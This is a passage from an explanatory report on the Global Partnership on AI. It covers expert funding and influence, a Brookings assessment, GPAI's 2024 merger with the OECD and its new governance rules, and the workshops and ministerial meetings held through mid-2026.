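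Singapore's part in the privacy project is also fairly well documented. Its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, worked with the experts on the demonstrations, and CEIMIA reported C$1.5 million from Singapore. By March 2024, CEIMIA had delivered an "introductory technical demonstration" of one privacy technology, a modest result compared with the two full demonstrations, on pandemics and transport, that the experts had planned.

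Here too, experts had ties to the institutions involved. Yeong Zee Kin, of the same Singaporean authority, belonged to the data governance group. Laurence Liew, who headed AI Singapore, co-chaired the innovation group while his institute helped build the portal for small firms. The experts served as individuals, but one who worked at the right institution could evidently help a project more than a recommendation to ministers could.

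Britain and Singapore provided at least four-fifths of CEIMIA's outside funding. Britain's grants included C$3.3 million for the work on data justice and data trusts, and the two countries together gave C$6.9 million. CEIMIA gave its total only as "more than C$7.7 million", but the contributions it listed add up to about C$8.6 million.

The Toulouse transport project is much weaker evidence that Members adopted the experts' work. In 2022, GPAI's experts wrote that a partnership with the city "will demonstrate" the use of AI for sustainable transport. They gave no budget or date, and did not mention Toulouse in the following year's report. Toulouse is also a city, not a Member, so even a successful project would not have shown that a Member had adopted their work.

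The claim about legislation is the most ambitious and has the least support. Martinez wrote in GPAI's 2023 report that the experts had presented some of their work to the United States Congress and the European Commission, and that it had found its way into "Executive Orders and AI directives". She did not name any order, directive or project.

Digital Watch's summary of the Kyoto session makes a similar claim, that some countries had put GPAI's guidelines into their legislation. The claim appears next to a passage on detection mechanisms, so it may refer to the experts' July 2023 proposal that companies provide a way to detect their models' output. But this was GPAI's own session, moderated by Martinez, and the machine-written summary names no country or law. Even a law with the same requirement would not prove that legislators took the idea from GPAI, since others were also proposing ways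 to identify AI-generated content.

### An assessment from outside

The American think tank Brookings assessed GPAI in September 2024, two months after the merger with the OECD was announced. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) harshly criticized the experts' work, finding "a dearth of useful outputs".

It traced much of the trouble to a misunderstanding about GPAI's purpose. Many experts had joined believing they would recommend policies and take part in international policymaking. Governments, including the United States and some large European countries, had insisted from the start that policy was their job and that GPAI should provide practical tools. The two declarations fit this explanation well. Ministers took note of the experts' policy recommendations and then ignored them, but they were increasingly willing to talk about projects. Macron's speech in Paris must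 have added to the confusion.

Brookings also argued that Canada and France had kept too much control. Their centres organised all the substantive work, so other Members felt little ownership of it. Governments also found it almost impossible to fund a centre run by another government. Britain and Singapore were able to fund CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, perhaps because it was a non-profit. Inria, a French public institute, may have been harder to fund. Because Members had joined on the understanding that they would pay little, the budget remained uncertain and staff changed often.

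Brookings thought a new international body needed at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Canada had promised CEIMIA at most C$2 million a year.

Brookings' verdict on the outputs deserves some caution, because Brookings did not examine the working groups' projects one by one and misdated the Canadian and French presidencies of the G7 by a year. It compared GPAI unfavourably with the OECD's expert network, which had contributed to a widely used definition of AI and a system for classifying it, but it also favoured the merger. Its account of frustrated experts is more convincing because it matches what the experts wrote in 2022.

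Brookings was much more positive about GPAI's growth from 15 founding members to 29, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. It called this GPAI's "most demonstrable success" and credited Canadian and French diplomacy. The growth does not show that governments were using the experts' work, but some countries outside GPAI were interested in it. In Kyoto, Slovakia was considering membership and wanted to know what GPAI did to support regulation, the kind of work that several existing Members had wanted to keep for themselves.

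## What replaced the expert plenary after 2024?

No single meeting replaced the expert plenary. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI, and the Experts Group became part of a much larger expert community whose rules do not provide for a yearly meeting of all its experts. "Plenary" now means a meeting of governments. Some experts attend workshops held around that meeting, and the three support centres report to it on their projects.

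### Why the old structure ended

The merger began with a problem over hosting the secretariat. The OECD hosted it under an agreement with Canada and France that ran until December 2023. According to the concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024), Members tried and failed to negotiate a new agreement in 2023. The note gives no reason. Members extended the hosting arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and 18 of them formed a working group to find a lasting solution.

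The group met five times and came up with two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint body on 7 March 2024 and approved the detailed plan in June, on condition that the text explained the role of the support centres more clearly. An unnamed Member also obtained clearer wording on equal treatment and control of the budget. The Executive Council approved the final version on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval.

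The merger was also meant to save money. Members had been paying €54,000 a year each towards the secretariat, which would come to almost €1.6 million if all 29 paid. The new secretariat relies mainly on the OECD's core budget, and only Members that do not already contribute to that budget pay a separate fee, initially €20,000 a year. At first this applied to six Members: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Their fees total €120,000 a year, so the OECD now pays most of the cost. Canada, France and Japan remained responsible for the centres.

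### The new rules

| | Experts Group, until 2024 | Expert community, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | Members and the experts themselves made nominations; a joint committee selected and the Council confirmed | Members nominate; the secretariat can invite others |
| Length of terms | Three years, renewable | No planned limit |
| Who meets in the "Plenary" | All the experts, once a year | Governments, at least twice a year, with centres and working group co-chairs as observers |
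| Who approves publications | The experts leading the project | The governmental Plenary, by consensus |
| What experts can issue separately | No separate brand | Their own projects and reports under an "affiliated brand", after Members have had three weeks to comment |

The new approval procedure probably matters most. The secretariat now drafts an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group and the Plenary for comments. It then writes the full document in consultation with experts. The Plenary must approve and "declassify" the document (the OECD's term for clearing it for release) before it can appear with the GPAI and OECD logos.

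A single government can therefore hold up a report. But an approved report has the backing of more than 40 governments, which the old Experts Group could not offer. The secretariat's job has changed just as much, since the old rules kept it out of the experts' substantive work.

Experts and centres can use the affiliated brand for work outside the official programme, which preserves some of the old freedom. The brand's logo and colours distinguish this work from what the Plenary has approved. GPAI's budget does not pay for such work. Members can comment on a proposal, but GPAI did not specify what happens if one objects.

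Experts also lost their half of the seats on the old Steering Committee. For the rest of 2024, the new Steering Group was to include 15 countries and the European Union, the three centres, and the co-chairs of ten working groups, four from GPAI and six from the OECD. Experts might well have outnumbered governments there, but this would have given them little power, because the group prepares proposals for the Plenary and makes no decisions itself.

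The OECD's network of experts, ONE AI, combined GPAI's four working groups with groups on subjects such as AI incidents, privacy, and computing and the climate. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the combined community has over 500 specialists. That is more than three times as many as the Experts Group had in 2023. The community is also less separate from governments, as the concept note explicitly includes officials, often those in charge of their country's AI strategy. The note provides for "continuous exchanges" between experts and governments through working groups, workshops and the Plenary, but it has no equivalent of the experts' annual report to ministers.

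### New Delhi and Belgrade

Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. In their declaration (GPAI, 2024), they promised to strengthen cooperation between Members and experts, which the experts had been asking for since Tokyo. They also recalled their December 2023 promise to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity", though it is hard to see how the merger did that.

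GPAI grew immediately from 28 countries and the European Union to 44 countries and the Union. Most of the newcomers came in as existing OECD members. They included Slovakia, which had still been considering whether to join GPAI nine months earlier in Kyoto. Because Slovakia chaired the OECD's working party on AI governance, the plan made it co-chair of the new Plenary alongside India.

The first governmental Plenary took place on 12 and 13 November 2024, and ministers met in Belgrade three weeks later. The record of their meeting (GPAI, 2024) includes an item on the expert community. Yuko Harayama, Sophie Fallaha and Aurélie Simard, who ran the centres in Tokyo, Montreal and Paris, described their centres' activities and main achievements. Karine Perset of the OECD secretariat then outlined the projects proposed for 2025.

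Before the merger, the chair of the Experts Group could speak to ministers for all the experts. The new structure has no such post. The Belgrade attendance list includes representatives of business, trade unions and the technical community, but no one listed as co-chair of an expert working group. It is a list of heads of delegation, so other experts may have attended.

In the Belgrade declaration (GPAI, 2024), ministers mentioned the centres and the expert community as supporters of GPAI's new model. They did not single out any of the experts' projects or repeat their 2023 promise to adopt relevant ones. Instead, they committed GPAI to "evidence-based analysis and development of best practices" on a long list of topics, from employment and data protection to biotechnology and farming. This was closer to the OECD's usual work than to the applied projects governments had originally wanted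 from GPAI. Ministers also confirmed that the organisation was still called GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

The Belgrade talks were an early example of decision by consensus. In July, GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. When someone suggested mentioning it again in December, the chair replied that Members did not fully agree, and the mention was left out. A contentious expert report could easily be left out for the same reason.

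### The Tokyo centre and its workshop

The third support centre opened on 1 July 2024 at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT). Like the other two, it has a seat on the Steering Group and attends the Plenary as an observer. The centres can propose practical projects and lead workshops. The concept note also mentions a "Lab", an "Incubator" and an "Academy"; the idea for the Academy came from the 2023 Montreal workshop. Members can name their own research institutes to help carry out projects locally, but these institutes also depend on national money.

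The Tokyo centre's first large event was an innovation workshop on 28 and 29 May 2025, the third in the series after Montreal and Paris. The ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* reports over 170 participants from 41 countries, 137 of them in person. The workshop was about as large as the old Experts Group, but 44% of its participants came from government agencies. Participants met to design new projects, whereas the old expert plenary discussed the year's results.

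Participants worked in 12 groups on four themes, and on the second day the groups with the same theme combined their ideas. They proposed:

- an "AI living lab" to collect and test good practices for poorer countries, a name the future of work group had used for its own project in 2020;
- a detailed map of AI governance frameworks, so that an organisation following one could see what else it had to do to meet another;
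- voluntary technical tools and contract terms for sharing data across borders, with an international sandbox to test them;
- a consortium to develop datasets for neglected languages and ways to measure whether AI treats different cultures properly;
- better tools for the safe use of open-source AI, beginning with a study of what was missing.

The data-sharing proposal continued the innovation group's work on standard licences. Lee Tiedrich of Duke University, where that group had held workshops, moderated a group on this theme. The slides in the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *GPAI Associated Project Updates* mark 11 of the 12 moderators as experts from the old GPAI or the OECD's AI bodies, so people who had done the work before the merger were still involved after it.

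Over 90% of the 76 participants who answered a survey were satisfied with the discussions. When asked what the workshop had meant to them, 36% chose meeting experts they did not know, and only 15% chose building consensus on issues for future GPAI and OECD meetings. The workshop seems to have worked better for making contacts than for agreeing on expert advice.

The centres presented the proposals to the Plenary in June. By November, a project on multilingual and multicultural AI was among those planned for 2026, according to the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). At least one theme from the workshop therefore reached the proposed 2026 plan. The project was labelled "GPAI-associated", apparently the name now used for work under the affiliated brand.

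The meeting at the OECD in Paris from 12 to 14 November 2025 came closest to the old expert plenary. A day of discussion on agentic AI (systems that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision) ran alongside the governments' meeting. Harayama and Merve Hickok, a guest researcher at the Tokyo centre, presented a plan to collect examples of its practical use, and participants wanted to include more regions and topics. The next day, the directors of the three centres presented their results for the year. In these workshops, experts met to discuss particular projects, but nobody asked the whole community for a common view.

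### The summit planned for Bratislava

Ministers had promised in Belgrade to meet next in Bratislava. In May 2025 Slovakia gave the dates as 25 and 26 November, in a note that the Council of the European Union published as *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). Slovakia planned for GPAI's ministers to adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" there, with guidance for 2026. The draft programme included a presentation of SAFE, the generative AI project that experts had proposed in 2023, so SAFE had at least survived the merger.

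Slovakia's education ministry and the OECD did organise an AI event in Bratislava that week, according to Radio Slovakia International's *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025). Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, lists its three main parts as a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education, and an OECD forum on education and skills. None of these has GPAI in its name. The high-level summit may have taken over part of the GPAI programme, but neither source confirms this.

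The OECD's official list of GPAI declarations ends with Belgrade, so ministers evidently did not adopt the planned declaration. They may still have met in Bratislava without adopting one, as happened at their next known meeting, in February 2026. The official record does not show whether GPAI cancelled the summit, postponed it or merged it into the forum.

### The Council of February 2026

GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during India's AI Impact Summit. The OECD's *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory’s activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists the meeting as a two-and-a-half-hour session, closed to the public. GPAI's own summits had usually lasted two days.

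Singapore and Korea chaired the meeting and issued a summary, published by GPAI (2026). Malta and Saudi Arabia had joined, which brought GPAI to 46 countries and the European Union. The summary lists these priorities:

- more data on AI policies, computing capacity and investment;
- a wider and easier reporting system for companies that follow the Hiroshima process's voluntary code of conduct;
- further analysis of new developments, including agentic AI;
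- more open-source tools in the OECD's catalogue for trustworthy AI;
- a policy toolkit for governments, including those outside GPAI;
- the effects of AI on agriculture and other important sectors.

Most of these build on databases, catalogues and reporting systems that the OECD runs. Agriculture had been a GPAI priority since 2023, and the experts have a clear role in analysing agentic AI. But ministers addressed the centres' own work in a separate paragraph, welcoming an update on pilots, challenges and activities for young people. They also credited GPAI with building "important bridges between research and AI policy development", but did not name a policy that had changed as a result.

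The three centres carried on with their projects. A student programme that all three had launched in 2025 began its second year in May 2026 with field research organised from Tokyo, according to the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on the Kickoff Meeting for the FY2026 Student-led Field Research Programme* (2026). The fourth innovation workshop took place in Rio de Janeiro on 19 and 20 May. The GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026) describes it as the first outside the centres' host cities. Of the participants surveyed in Tokyo, 47% had preferred holding workshops in different cities around the world, and 25% had preferred to keep rotating among the three centres.

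Governments and experts met again in Paris from 9 to 11 June 2026. The GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026) calls this the fifth Plenary and says the expert community met alongside it. Harayama presented case studies based on interviews with companies and other organisations. These were probably the examples of agentic AI that the centre had set out to collect the previous autumn.

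It is unclear how secure the older centres' funding is. Canada originally promised CEIMIA five years of funding, which would have run out in 2025 if it began with GPAI's launch in 2020. CEIMIA and the Paris centre at Inria were both still reporting to ministers in February 2026. The concept note had said that their governments would continue to fund them, but gave no amount or end date.
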